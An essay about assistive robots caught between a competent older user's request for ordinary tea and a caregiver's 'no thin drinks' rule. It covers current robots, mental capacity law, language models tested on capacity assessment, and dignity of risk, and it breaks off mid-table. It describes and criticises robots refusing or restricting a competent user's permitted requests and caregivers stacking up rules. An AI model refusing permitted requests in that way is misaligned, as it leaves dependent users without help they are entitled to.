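# Assistive robots caught between a competent user's request and a caregiver's safety rule

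## The conflict, the people and the machines

Assistive robots help disabled or older people with everyday tasks such as eating, drinking, dressing and getting about. Many of their users also depend on other people, who have their own views about what is safe. A robot can therefore receive conflicting instructions when the person it assists asks for something that a clinician or relative has already ruled out. The conflict is hardest to settle when that person is able to decide for themselves and the risk falls mainly on them.

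In an invented case, Rosa is 74. A stroke left her unable to walk or prepare a drink, but she thinks and speaks clearly. A swallowing specialist has prescribed thickened drinks because thin ones (water, coffee, ordinary tea) may enter her lungs, though clinicians disagree about how much such precautions help. Her daughter has entered "no thin drinks" in the settings of Rosa's assistive robot. Rosa asks the robot for a cup of ordinary tea.

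Nobody here is being unreasonable, but it matters that the specialist didn't program the robot. The specialist gave Rosa a prescription, which someone able to walk and use a kettle could quietly ignore. The daughter turned it into a setting on the robot, and that setting applies whether or not Rosa agrees.

Rosa is the *user*, the person who makes the request and receives the robot's help. A *caregiver* is anyone with a recognised part in her care, whether a clinician, a paid care worker, a relative or a friend, so the specialist and the daughter are both caregivers. A *caregiver's rule* is a standing instruction from a caregiver that forbids or limits something the robot could do for the user, such as "No thin drinks". *Arbitration* is the procedure the robot uses to decide what to do when the request and the rule conflict. A robot arbitrates in effect even if its designers never considered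 such conflicts, because it still either brings the tea or doesn't.

*Decision-making capacity* is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time, and a "competent" person has that ability. Rosa is competent to decide about the tea. Withholding it for her own good, without her consent, would be *paternalism*. Calling an act paternalism leaves open whether it is justified. The opposing principle, which people in disability and elder care call *dignity of risk*, is that treating people with dignity includes letting them take reasonable risks.

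### What each party can lose

Tea could enter Rosa's lungs and cause pneumonia, which can be fatal, but going without it would deprive her of a small pleasure and some of her say over her afternoon. That loss can matter more to someone who depends on others for food and drink than to someone who can walk to the kitchen. Sadiq (2025), *People with motor impairments help develop robotic feeding assistant*, includes a radio interview with Jonathan Ko, a Seattle patent attorney who is paralysed from the neck down. Before Ko had full-time care, he sometimes did not know whether a meal was coming. In the same interview, Amal Nanavati, a roboticist who works with Ko, says some people eat faster than they would like because the caregiver sets the pace and going along with it feels easier than objecting.

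The swallowing specialist can lose a patient to the danger the prescription was meant to prevent, and may be held responsible. The specialist can also lose information, since patients have a reason to share less if their robots enforce everything a specialist advises.

The daughter could lose her mother, and would then have to live with having foreseen the danger. She may also lose whatever freedom the robot gave her. *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026) describes Brenda and Brian Marquis, a couple in New Hampshire. Brian has dementia and a traumatic brain injury, and Brenda was afraid to leave him at home for long. With a robot in the apartment, she now goes out for groceries or to a mahjong game. Relatives can go out like this only as long as they trust the robot to stick to the plan.

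The company that makes or runs the robot is also a party to the conflict, though the household probably doesn't think of it as one. It can lose lawsuits, a regulator's goodwill, and customers, and its customers may want opposite things if the daughter pays for the robot and the mother uses it. Companies also set their own limits. The maker of Obi, a commercial feeding robot, intends it for people who can chew and swallow without help, and excludes people with swallowing disorders unless an experienced physician or therapist considers it safe. The company designs the settings screen too. If the screen offers only "allow" and "forbid", the daughter cannot choose "warn her first", even if she would have preferred it.

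### What the machines can do in late 2026

*Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak, 2023) distinguishes robots that help through physical interaction, such as feeding someone or moving objects for them, from socially assistive robots, which keep people company or encourage them to exercise. Rosa's robot is physically assistive. The 87 papers it reviews concentrate on getting about, feeding, and housework, which includes fetching things. Dressing, bathing and managing medicines get far less attention than people's needs would suggest. Half of the papers involved no participants with disabilities, so good results in this field often come from tests with able-bodied volunteers.

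Potter, Hawley and colleagues (2026) write in *Assistive Robotics for Healthy Aging* that few assistive robots help older people day to day, despite years of work and considerable investment.

Fetching is the task closest to Rosa's request. The Marquises' robot is a Stretch 4, a wheeled machine with a telescoping arm and a gripper. Its maker, the Californian company Hello Robot, sells it to researchers and developers for $29,950. According to Hello Robot's *Stretch Assist* page, the company does not yet sell the robot for individual use, though a small number of people can try one at home with its engineers and an occupational therapist. O'Brien reports that the typical version can retrieve a water bottle and hold it out while a person drinks through a straw, which a prescription like Rosa's forbids.

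The robot in the Marquis home mostly gives reminders. A University of New Hampshire laboratory runs it, and the couple call it Robbie. Several times a day it rolls into the living room and asks Brian whether he wants to exercise, or reminds him to eat lunch or drink water. It follows a programmed care protocol that includes medicine reminders, an evening routine, and prompts to wash that start only once Brian has entered the bathroom. A copy of the protocol hangs on the couple's wall.

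In a second deployment, the relation between person and machine was quite different, because the user steered the robot and software helped with finding objects, crossing rooms and avoiding collisions. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes this twelve-day deployment in the home of a man with complete paralysis from a spinal cord injury. He wore a fabric sleeve with 128 electrodes on each forearm, which picked up the faint muscle signals that remain when someone tries to move a paralysed hand. Software translated those signals into commands for a Stretch 3, the previous model. He used the robot for eleven kinds of task, including drinking, opening doors, wiping surfaces and positioning a tablet to photograph an aquarium.

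Feeding robots have been on the market for longer. Obi is one, although *WAFFLE* (2025), a paper on timing the next bite, describes its adoption as limited. Many people use the Kinova Jaco, a robotic arm that mounts on a wheelchair, but the commercial version requires the user to command every movement. Nanavati has talked to people who needed from five to 45 minutes to get a single bite to their mouths with it. The University of Washington's research version adds a camera, a force sensor in the fork, and software that directs the arm to pick up food and bring it to the mouth. Ko ate ten meals with it at home over a week in September 2024, with a stop switch beside his head. He called the experience great, although the robot also came close to feeding his mug, which has a face on it.

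Other feeding trials are similarly small. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira, 2026) describes two that used large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In the trial of a system called FEAST, two people with disabilities spent five days at home adjusting the robot's behaviour in their own words. In the VoicePilot trial, eleven older adults directed an Obi by voice, and ambiguous commands sometimes made the robot do things nobody had intended. This matters for Rosa, since "tea" could mean thickened tea. The longest home trial among these lasted a month. Tapomayukh Bhattacharjee of Cornell University presented it at a forum in Seoul, which The Korea Daily covered in *Care Robots* (2026).

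Moving a person's body is harder, and care staff badly want help with it. In a survey of 115 nursing home workers reported by The Korea Daily, moving and transferring residents ranked as both the heaviest burden and the area where they most wanted robots. Older people living in the community, whom the same institute surveyed separately, put emergencies and safety first. Waseda University and its partners have built AIREC, a humanoid that lifted a mannequin out of bed and set it in a wheelchair without human help. According to 凤凰网's *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix, the mannequin weighed 15 kilograms and had its wrists and knees loosely secured, and the robot's shoulders are too weak for real people above about 50 kilograms. AIREC also replays movements learned in simulation without correcting them as it goes, and a real person will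 not lie as still as a mannequin. Chinese companies already have lifting and transfer machines on trial in care homes. Dressing remains mostly a research topic; a Waseda researcher showed work on humanoids that dress people and change their posture at the same Seoul forum.

Monitoring is further along as a product, partly because it doesn't need a robotic arm. *“赛博护工”走入养老场景* (2026), from China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), describes a vest that inflates airbags within 0.15 seconds of sensing a fall and then messages the wearer's children and family doctor. The same article covers a toileting robot that comes when the user presses a button and navigates without cameras to protect privacy.

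Rosa's robot is slightly more capable than one she could buy, because these deployments don't demonstrate a robot reliably making hot tea on its own from a spoken request. But the risk to her lungs comes from bringing a thin drink within reach of her mouth, which a robot can already do. If she had asked for water, almost everything in her case would be possible today.

### What a body adds

Suppose Rosa had only a chatbot. She could ask it whether one cup of tea would hurt her, but even if it answered badly, someone would still have to boil the water and could think again first. The robot both receives the request and carries it out, with no person in between. If Rosa chokes, the company cannot say that its product only gave advice.

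Refusal also matters more when it comes from a robot than from a chatbot. If a chatbot declines to help, the user can open another web page or phone a friend, but for some people a robot has no such substitute. Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia and does not speak, calls Stretch 4 "my only means of interacting with my physical environment" in Hello Robot's launch announcement, and says its controls make it feel like an extension of his body. *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates* (2018), whose title expresses a similar idea, describes people with profound motor deficits steering a robot to a shelf, picking up a water bottle, and bringing the straw within a centimetre of a magnet behind a mannequin's lips. If such a robot stops responding to requests, the user's position is closer to that of someone whose arm has stopped working than to that of someone whose adviser has said no.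 Some writers go further and argue that refusal can amount to restraint.

The more of the work a robot takes over, the more chances there are to build a refusal into it. A Jaco arm in its commercial form goes where the user drives it, whatever is in the cup. Yang and colleagues' system can already locate an object that the user names aloud, and someone could program a robot that finds the right cup unaided to leave it on the shelf. Automation that spares the user 45-minute bites can therefore also give the daughter a way to enforce her rule.

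A robot is also in the room with Rosa, whereas a chatbot has only what she types. Stretch 4 combines its own cameras and sensors with others in the home to work out where it is and who is nearby. A robot beside Rosa might detect that she is slumped in her chair, that she coughs after the first sip, or that nobody else is home to help. This could make it safer to bring the tea, because the robot could watch while she drinks and call for help. It could also mean that the robot reports every cup to her daughter, much as the airbag vest reports a fall to the wearer's children. But some people who inhale liquid don't cough at all, so a robot that listened for coughing would miss them, and a camera can get a face wrong, as with Ko's mug.

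### Variations on Rosa's case

The case as described is fairly simple because Rosa is competent and she is the one in danger. Changing one fact at a time shows which facts the answer depends on.

In one variation, her capacity is in doubt. For example, she seems confused this evening, or she describes the risk correctly at noon and denies it at four. Real users are not always clearly competent or clearly incompetent. Brian Marquis has dementia and does what Robbie prompts him to do, yet he told O'Brien that the prompting "just really kind of set me free almost".

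In another case, the robot has to carry boiling water to make the tea, and a grandchild is playing on the floor along its path. This is *third-party risk*, danger that the requested action brings to people other than the user. Rosa's willingness to accept a risk to her own lungs does not settle whether the robot should endanger the child.

The remaining change is in who owns the robot. Rosa may have bought it with her own money, or a care provider may own it and place it in her room along with the bed and the hoist. A Stretch costs nearly $30,000, so many users will not be the buyers. Governments may also supply robots. At the Seoul forum, a South Korean health ministry official said that the state would move towards supplying care robots, with public support such as welfare equipment and vouchers. Rosa might then be asking for tea from a robot that her daughter configured, a care provider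 manages and taxpayers paid for.

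## When a user is competent to decide

So far we have assumed that Rosa is competent. In a real home, somebody has to work out whether the person asking for tea is able to decide about tea. The answer matters because overriding someone who can decide (philosophers call this hard paternalism) needs a far stronger defence than protecting someone who cannot (soft paternalism). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* describes two moral failures: crediting people with an ability they lack leaves them unprotected, and denying an ability they have takes away their power to direct their own lives.

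Capacity depends on the decision and the time. Rosa might be able to decide about tea but not about a complicated loan, and she might be able to decide at noon but not at midnight with a fever. General intelligence is a poor guide to capacity, because the tea decision involves only a few facts, and a clever person can still deny that those facts apply to them. Diagnosis is also a poor guide. According to *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007), a review for doctors, no diagnosis always means that a conscious patient lacks capacity. Whether a stroke affects the ability to decide depends on where and how badly it damages the brain, so Rosa's inability to walk is not evidence about her judgement.

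A person can have capacity and still disagree with the doctor. If capacity required agreement, Rosa could pass only by giving up the tea, and there would be no point in asking her. Agreement can also hide incapacity. Appelbaum cites a study of 302 acutely ill hospital patients in which as many as 48% were not competent to consent to treatment. Their clinical teams had noticed this in only about a quarter of those patients. Some of the others presumably went unnoticed because they agreed to what was proposed.

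### The legal test and the four abilities

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, requires everyone to presume that a person has the capacity to decide until somebody establishes otherwise. Nobody may conclude that a person cannot decide before taking all practicable steps to help them do so. The Act's official notes give two examples of such help, a setting where the person feels comfortable and an expert who helps them express their views. For Rosa, help might mean turning off the television and finding her glasses.

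The Act also contains the *unwise-decision principle*, under which an unwise decision is not enough to show that the person cannot decide. This matters a great deal for Rosa, because a caregiver's rule makes every request against it look unwise. An odd choice can be a good reason to ask whether someone is able to decide, for instance when a person who has been careful for years suddenly wants to drink from a vase, but the choice alone does not settle the question.

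The questions follow a *functional test*, which looks at how someone makes the decision rather than at their diagnosis or what they choose. Under the Act, people lack capacity if they cannot understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, use or weigh it, or communicate the decision by any means. The inability must come from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. Whoever claims that someone lacks capacity must show that this is more likely than not, so Rosa doesn't have to prove that she has it.

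Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso set out a similar list of four abilities in *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988): understanding the information, appreciating that it applies to oneself, reasoning with it, and expressing a choice. The Act doesn't name appreciation, but an English assessor can usually treat a failure to appreciate the information as a failure to "use or weigh" it. The questions below are ones Appelbaum recommends, adapted to Rosa's case.

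| Ability | Question for Rosa | An answer that shows the ability | An answer that raises doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | What did the specialist tell you about thin drinks? | "They can go into my lungs and give me pneumonia." | "They stain your teeth." |
| Appreciating | What could happen to you if you drink this? | "It could happen to me. It might even kill me." | "That's for people who've had a stroke. I haven't." |
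| Reasoning | What makes ordinary tea better than thickened tea? | "I can't stand the thick stuff. I'd rather have one real cup and take the chance." | "Nothing can go wrong on a Sunday." |
| Expressing a choice | Have you decided? | "Yes. Ordinary tea, please." | Yes, then no, then yes again, all within a minute |

Rosa's reason for wanting the tea is a matter of taste, and the assessor doesn't have to share it. Appelbaum notes that the reasoning criterion concerns how patients reach a choice, and that they have the right to make unreasonable choices. Patients also need to be given the information before anyone tests whether they understand it. If nobody explained the prescription to Rosa, a bad answer about thin drinks shows that her caregivers failed to inform her.

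Appreciation is the easiest of the four to misjudge. If Rosa says, "I don't believe the thickener does much," an assessor might record this as denial. But clinicians also disagree about how much it helps, so she may be well informed. Denying that she had a stroke would be stronger evidence that she lacks appreciation.

A user can express a choice without speaking. Henry Evans, who uses the Stretch robot, does not speak, but this is no reason to think he cannot decide. If a robot recognises only spoken answers, a missing answer may be due to a fault in the robot.

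### Should more danger mean a higher standard?

Choosing between two flavours of thickened tea takes almost no ability, but many people feel that choosing to risk a fatal pneumonia should require more. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended this idea, known as the *sliding scale*, in the 1980s. They argued that any standard of competence has to balance people's self-determination against their well-being. As the possible harm grows, letting an incompetent person choose becomes a worse mistake relative to overruling a competent one, so the required ability should rise.

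The idea that riskier decisions should require greater capacity has plenty of support. Appelbaum thinks it makes sense as policy and reflects what courts do, and an English judgment states that "the more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required". Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, reviewed 41 publications on the dispute and found 22 in favour.

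Critics reply that the sliding scale lets disapproval of a choice pass as doubt about competence. Mark Wicclair, whose objections Berens and Kim summarise, warns that paternalists can set the standard too high to meet whenever they think the risk is great. The promise never to overrule a competent patient would then give patients very little protection. Rosa's daughter could override her mother without admitting it, by saying that her mother had failed the test. Carl Elliott makes the related point that the scale merges the question of whether a patient is competent with the question of whether others should respect the decision.

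Another objection concerns *asymmetry*. If refusing thickened drinks is riskier than accepting them, the sliding scale seems to imply that Rosa could be competent to say yes but incompetent to say no to the same question. In *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, Govert den Hartogh replies that competence concerns the choice between the options, so a dangerous option can raise the standard for the whole choice, whichever option the person prefers. This removes the inconsistency, but it also means that if Rosa fell short of the raised standard, her agreement to the thickened drinks would not count as a competent decision either, though few caregivers would think to question it.

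Psychiatrists interviewed for *Difficult Capacity Cases*, a study across three jurisdictions, described a case close to Rosa's. A woman with anorexia nervosa and a swallowing disorder wanted to decide what to eat, and one assessor found she lacked capacity. A speech and language therapist clarified that certain foods carried less risk of choking than people had thought, and a psychiatrist then found she had capacity. Other support may also have helped her. But on a sliding scale, the new estimate of the risk could have been enough to change the finding, even if nothing in her mind had changed. Since clinicians disagree about how much thickening protects people, Rosa's competence might depend on which specialist she saw.

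In twelve of the publications in Berens and Kim's review, more risk calls only for more evidence of competence, and the standard stays the same. This alternative keeps most of the appeal of the sliding scale. If the risk is high, an assessor might question Rosa twice or ask a colleague to check, but her reasoning would not have to be any better than for a trivial choice. The two views would differ for a robot's designers, although some authors doubt that they differ in practice. Designers can write "check again on another day" into a procedure much more easily than they can define a higher grade of reasoning. Checking can also end, whereas an assessor can always raise a standard a little further. For these reasons, requiring more evidence seems better for Rosa's robot than raising the standard.

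### Supported decisions

A more radical challenge comes from Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. It recognises that disabled people have *legal capacity*, the standing to make decisions that count in law, on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life. It also obliges states to provide any support people may need to exercise that capacity. The UN committee that monitors the convention has concluded that states should not take away someone's legal capacity because they did badly on a test of mental ability. It wants *supported decision-making*, in which others help the person decide, to replace *substituted decision-making*, in which someone else decides for them. Where support fails, the committee says others should follow their best interpretation of the person's will and preferences, not their own view of the person's best interests.

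Rosa's case supports the challenge. She would face questions about her competence only because she needs a machine to fetch the cup, while someone who could make her own tea would not have to pass a test first.

Defenders of capacity tests answer that some people cannot decide even with support, such as someone who is unconscious or has very advanced dementia. Somebody else then has to choose, and calling that choice an interpretation of the person's will may only make the chooser's power harder to see. Will and preferences can also conflict, as when someone who has guarded her health for decades shouts for tea while delirious. Many defenders therefore accept substituted decisions, but only after reasonable attempts at support, which is close to the order the English Act already prescribes.

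The two sides disagree much less about Rosa than about the delirious woman. Rosa can decide, and either side would want the people around her to make deciding easier. A robot could help with that. Merck Manuals' *Capacity (Competence) and Incapacity* reports that people looking for less restrictive alternatives to guardianship increasingly consider technological assistance. Rosa's robot could repeat the specialist's explanation at her pace, show her a picture of where the liquid goes, or call the specialist so she can ask her own questions.

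### Hard cases

Suppose Rosa describes the risk correctly at noon and denies it at four. Appelbaum advises assessors to examine a person at two different times, where possible, before finding incapacity, and to look for treatable causes such as fever, lack of oxygen or sedation. New confusion in someone who may be inhaling liquid could be a sign of infection, so the robot should alert someone whether or not Rosa gets the tea. Even if she has forgotten the noon conversation, Rosa can decide at four if she can keep the facts in mind long enough to choose.

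Competence should also be judged for the particular decision when a user has early dementia. Appelbaum reports that more than half of people with mild-to-moderate dementia may have impaired capacity for decisions about treatment or research, and that everyone with more severe dementia does, but those decisions are often harder than Rosa's decision about tea. *Respect for Autonomy and Dementia Care in Nursing Homes* argues against treating everyone whose ability to plan has declined as incompetent to consent to everyday care, because a badly planned action is still not an accident. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska goes further, arguing that many people in the middle stage of Alzheimer's disease can still value things even when they can no longer reason through a treatment decision, and that others should help them pursue what they value. So even if Rosa failed the test, her wish for tea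 would still matter.

A person with depression can understand a risk but care less about the outcome. Rosa might describe pneumonia accurately and add, "What does it matter?" According to Appelbaum, 20 to 25% of patients admitted to hospital with depression have some impairment of capacity, while milder depression may cause none. A robot should not treat a user as incompetent because she is gloomy, but a remark like Rosa's is a good reason to get a person to talk to her.

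One glass of wine doesn't stop most people from understanding a warning about tea. If Rosa were too drunk to understand it, the obvious remedy would be to wait, since she would probably be sober by morning. A short delay would restrict her much less than a lasting finding of incapacity. Alcohol can also make swallowing less safe, so the risk itself may be higher that evening.

In the last case, Rosa has spent a year telling everyone that she would never risk her lungs, and now she wants the tea. The change is worth asking her about, because she may have grown tired of thickened drinks or forgotten why she avoided thin ones. If she can still decide, her present choice replaces the old one, since advance care instructions normally take effect only once a person has lost capacity. The problem is harder when the person has lost capacity, and Jaworska would often give their current values more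 weight than their earlier instructions.

### What a robot could observe, and what it could not establish

A robot in Rosa's home could notice that she has asked for tea four times in ten minutes, that her speech is slower than yesterday, or that she took a sleeping tablet an hour ago. It could ask her to explain the risk in her own words and compare her answer with last week's. The most widely used capacity interview, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, takes about 20 minutes. A robot that is there all day could collect a much longer record, which might help a clinician if Rosa agreed to share it.

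These observations can't establish incapacity because they have too many possible explanations. Four requests in ten minutes could mean that Rosa has forgotten the first three, or that she is annoyed because the robot hasn't moved. Some stroke survivors choose the wrong word while understanding everything. The robot may not know whether anyone explained the prescription to her, or whether she gives a different answer because her daughter is listening. A quiz from a robot would rely heavily on verbal recall, which can put people with dementia at a disadvantage. *Standardization of criteria in MacCAT‐T and MacCAT‐CR for monoclonal anti–beta‐amyloid antibodies* points out that even the MacArthur interview has this weakness.

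Frequent quizzes would also become less informative. *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, an article on language models and informed consent, compares this danger to people clicking through terms and conditions. After a week Rosa might say "lungs, pneumonia, yes, tea please" without thinking, and the robot would again record that she understood. She might also find the quizzes insulting. In *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, Respess, Blalock and Lobaton describe a pilot study in which 11 older adults and 9 family care partners met a humanoid robot intended for people with mild cognitive impairment. Many participants worried about patronising or infantilising language.

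### Language models as assessors

Designers might hope that a language model could do the interpreting. *Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence*, an earlier article on capacity assessment, suggests that computers may be better suited to such a personal judgement than they seem, because large models can consider billions of variables at once. Researchers have since tested models on related tasks.

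The closest test is *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026), a Turkish study that gave ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet anonymised summaries of 234 cases that courts had referred to a hospital. Each model picked one of five outcomes, from no guardianship to full guardianship, and the researchers compared its choice with the recommendation of a board of three specialists. Gemini did best, matching the board in 86.3% of cases. But the board had recommended full guardianship in 65.8% of all cases, so choosing it every time would have matched the board that often.

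The models did worst on 27 people the board had placed in a category for old age, disability or serious illness. They got only about 30% of these right, and most often chose full guardianship instead. The comparison was not entirely fair, because this category depends on the person's own request for guardianship and the summaries left out whether the person had made one. Still, the errors mostly left people with less say than the board's decision did. Rosa is old and disabled and has a serious condition, so a model with this tendency could easily misjudge her.

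*Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with 18 physicians and 17 psychologists on decisions about support for people with neurodevelopmental disorders. In both groups, ratings of how well a patient functioned were not significantly associated with decisions about whether the patient was eligible for support. The models reported more intellectual humility than the experts did, but this was unrelated to how consistent their decisions were, so a model's modest tone is no reason to trust its finding.

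Revising prompts can bring models' answers closer to doctors', at least on the cases used to make the revisions. In *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) gave three older models and five physicians 44 yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy, six of them on capacity. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The models' agreement with the physicians' majority view rose from between 0 and 0.32 to between 0.73 and 0.82 after the researchers revised the prompts. They kept revising until they could not reduce the disagreements on those 44 cases any further, so the higher figures may not carry over to new cases.

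*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, published in July 2026, reports a more encouraging result from psychiatry. Ten models read transcripts of three simulated interviews, and 108 early-career clinicians watched the recordings. The best models reached an accuracy of 0.72, at the 64th percentile of the clinicians. The clinicians tended to infer symptoms too readily, while the models more often marked an item "not assessable", especially when judging it required seeing the patient. This would be useful behavior in Rosa's robot, provided that "not assessable" left the presumption of capacity in place and did not count against her.

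Newer models would probably score higher on all of these tasks, but specialists would still need to examine each person first, as they did in the Turkish study before the models received a summary. The *Mental Capacity Report* (2026) by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers calls it "profoundly problematic" to rely on AI to complete capacity assessments, even with humans involved. It cites a social worker whose transcription tool produced a summary indicating suicidal thoughts that the client had never mentioned. An invented sentence like that in Rosa's record could have much more serious consequences for her than going without a cup of tea.

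### Who should decide, and what the robot should presume meanwhile

Appelbaum and Grisso noted in 1988 that only a court can formally determine competence. Appelbaum later added that sending every doubtful case to a judge would probably bring the medical and legal systems to a halt, so doctors make most findings in practice. In England and Wales, people who provide everyday care may also act on a reasonable belief that someone lacks capacity, if they have taken reasonable steps to check. The Court of Protection can settle disputes.

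Rosa's daughter may notice a change in her mother before anyone else does, so an assessor should listen to her. But because she wrote the rule, she should not be the sole judge of whether her mother is competent to challenge it. The swallowing specialist can explain the risk better than anyone but has a stake in the prescription. Doctors without a stake can also be unreliable. In one study that Appelbaum cites, agreement among five physicians who watched the same videotaped assessments had a kappa of only 0.14. Giving physicians specific legal standards raised it to 0.46, still far from full agreement.

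If there is real doubt about Rosa's competence, a trained person who did not write the rule should assess it by working through structured questions with her. The finding should state which decision it covers and the date on which it must be reviewed. The robot can store and apply that finding but should not make its own.

Until such a finding exists, the robot should presume that Rosa is competent. If it demanded proof, it would do so every time she asked for a drink, and she may have no other way of getting one. The strongest worry about this presumption is that a robot may be alone at night with a user who has undiagnosed dementia, without the other people who would normally notice that something was wrong. Even professionals easily miss incapacity, as they did among the 302 hospital patients.

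That is a reason for the robot to watch for specific signs, such as Rosa denying that she had a stroke or being unable to say what she has just asked for. Her age, her diagnosis and her wanting something against the rule should not count as signs. If the robot detects a sign, it should first try to help her by repeating the question or waiting a few minutes, and then contact a person. Holding back the tea during that call could be reasonable, because the danger is serious and the delay is short. The robot should tell her what it is doing and keep offering drinks she can safely have. If nobody answers, it should keep trying and check with her again, so that it does not treat her as unable to decide just because a call went unanswered.

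## Dignity of risk

Even if Rosa is competent, it doesn't follow that anyone has to help her do something dangerous. The usual argument for helping her is dignity of risk, which started as an argument about people with intellectual disabilities, many of them far younger than Rosa.

Robert Perske, a former pastoral counsellor who ran an association for disabled children in Omaha, Nebraska, won an award that paid for a study trip to Denmark and Sweden. He described what he saw there in *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (1972). "Mentally retarded" was then the standard term for people with intellectual disabilities, but many people now find it offensive.

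In Stockholm he found social clubs for disabled young people and college students. To become a full member, a disabled person had to learn to travel alone from home to the clubroom in the city centre. Organisers sometimes took a group to an unfamiliar district for the evening and left the members to find their own way back, asking strangers if they had to. In the Örebro district, a 19-year-old with Down's syndrome operated a punch press that could have crushed his hand. Fifteen deaf young men with intellectual disabilities ran heavy lathes. Because they couldn't hear when a lathe was about to break, their foreman taught them to watch for it.

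Perske asked for a "fair and prudent share" of risk, in keeping with what each person could do, and he stressed that the risks in the workshops were normal for the industry. He objected to redesigning a task just because a disabled worker would be doing it, if that worker could do it as safely as anyone else. Not all of his examples look prudent. He wrote approvingly of the spiral staircases in Swedish homes for disabled people, while noting that someone who walked down the wrong side could die.

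### The argument and its premises

The article consists mostly of anecdotes, but the argument behind them goes roughly like this:

1. Ordinary adults take risks.
2. People learn, and come to respect themselves, partly by taking risks.
3. Removing all risk from someone's life marks that person as lesser.
4. So overprotecting people harms them, even if it keeps them safe.

Rosa is better compared with people who share her condition but can reach a kettle than with most adults, who can drink tea without risking pneumonia. In the review *Use of modified diets to prevent aspiration in oropharyngeal dysphagia*, the Irish geriatrician O'Keeffe (2018) reports that half to two-thirds of patients with swallowing problems don't fully follow advice to change their diet, and that some sneak ordinary food and drinks. Rosa's request is therefore quite normal for someone in her position, though this doesn't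 show that these patients are right not to follow the advice.

The claim about learning fits a teenager crossing Stockholm much better than it fits Rosa, because she already knows how to drink tea. The claim about self-respect fits her better, though the evidence for it is mostly personal testimony. In Meadours and Gaventa's *Dignity of Risk*, James Meadours recalls entering the American disability system shortly before he turned 17 and later living in a group home. In 1992, while watching the Super Bowl with friends from church, he decided to move out and get his own place. In *What Du Bois and I Know About Dignity of Risk*, Garland-Thomson (2022) writes about growing up with unusually shaped hands and arms among people who did not expect someone like her. Going out among them hurt her self-esteem, but she thinks the benefits were greater. Such accounts are good evidence of what a risk can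 mean to someone, but weaker evidence of how risks usually turn out, because people whose risks ended badly are less likely to publish an essay.

Self-respect also seems to depend more on having the choice than on taking the risk. If Rosa thinks it over and decides to stay with thickened tea, she loses no dignity, so a robot designed around this principle would have no reason to talk her into drinking unthickened tea.

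Perske's best evidence for the third premise concerns building codes. When a small group of disabled people moved into a two-storey house, some local governments required an outside fire escape, special exits and expensive fire detectors. None of those rules applied when a professional's family of the same size moved into the same house. Some disabled residents may have needed longer to get out, which could justify a fire escape, but the rules applied to anyone labelled disabled, regardless of how fast they could move.

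The premise, however, is about removing *all* risk, and "no thin drinks" removes only one. Rosa's daughter could fairly reply that her mother still takes plenty of others. But rules are easy to add to a robot, and nobody has to be in the room to enforce them. The daughter might next add "no sharp knives", then "no balcony", then "no visitors after dark". Each rule might be sensible, but together they could leave Rosa living like a patient in her own home.

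If the premises hold, overprotection is a harm, and sometimes even a danger. Perske describes two teenage residents of an institution who asked to join the search for a ten-year-old boy lost in freezing woods. Staff took some time to approve the request, and the two then found him. But the argument does not establish how large the harm of overprotection is, so it cannot show by itself that the harm outweighs a risk of pneumonia. It does show that "better safe than sorry" is a bad reason for a rule, because it ignores the harm that overprotection does.

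### How the principle entered law and care

Australia has written the principle into law. Section 23 of its Aged Care Act 2024, in force since 1 November 2025, gives people who use government-funded aged care a right to "take personal risks, including in pursuit of the individual's quality of life". The full text appears in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Statement of Rights* (2025). The department's explainer, *The new Statement of Rights*, says older people control how they live, "even if there is some personal risk".

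The right gives limited protection. Section 24 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) requires care providers to take "all reasonable and proportionate steps" to respect it, but they may limit it to protect other people's rights, including those of their workers, or to comply with other laws such as workplace safety law. Nobody can enforce the right in court, although Rosa could complain to a commissioner. The duty applies only to providers of funded care, so it would not cover a setting that her daughter had entered on a robot the family bought privately.

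The department's *Strengthened Aged Care Quality Standards* (2025) set out more detailed duties and require providers to support dignity of risk. In care homes, they call for drinks that "meet each individual's assessed needs" and are "in accordance with each individual's choice", but no single drink meets both requirements for Rosa.

British guidance covers her situation. The Royal College of Speech and Language Therapists (RCSLT) represents the profession that treats swallowing problems. Its *Eating and drinking with acknowledged risks* (2021) sets out how a team and a patient can decide together when eating or drinking is risky. The situations it lists include a person with capacity who understands the risks and wants to carry on anyway. The team then looks for ways to make drinking safer, such as sitting upright and keeping the mouth clean, and the patient's doctor should plan ahead for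 chest infections.

Some American assisted living facilities use *negotiated risk agreements*. The resident and the facility write down what the resident wants to do, why the facility thinks it is dangerous, which alternatives they considered and what they agreed on. State rules on these agreements differ widely.

| | What people discuss | What they record | When they review it |
|---|---|---|---|
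| Australian standards | Risks to the person's health, safety and wellbeing, and ways to manage them | The person's goals and preferences, the risks, and how workers can help manage them | Regularly, and after an incident, a new risk, or a change in the person's preferences or abilities |
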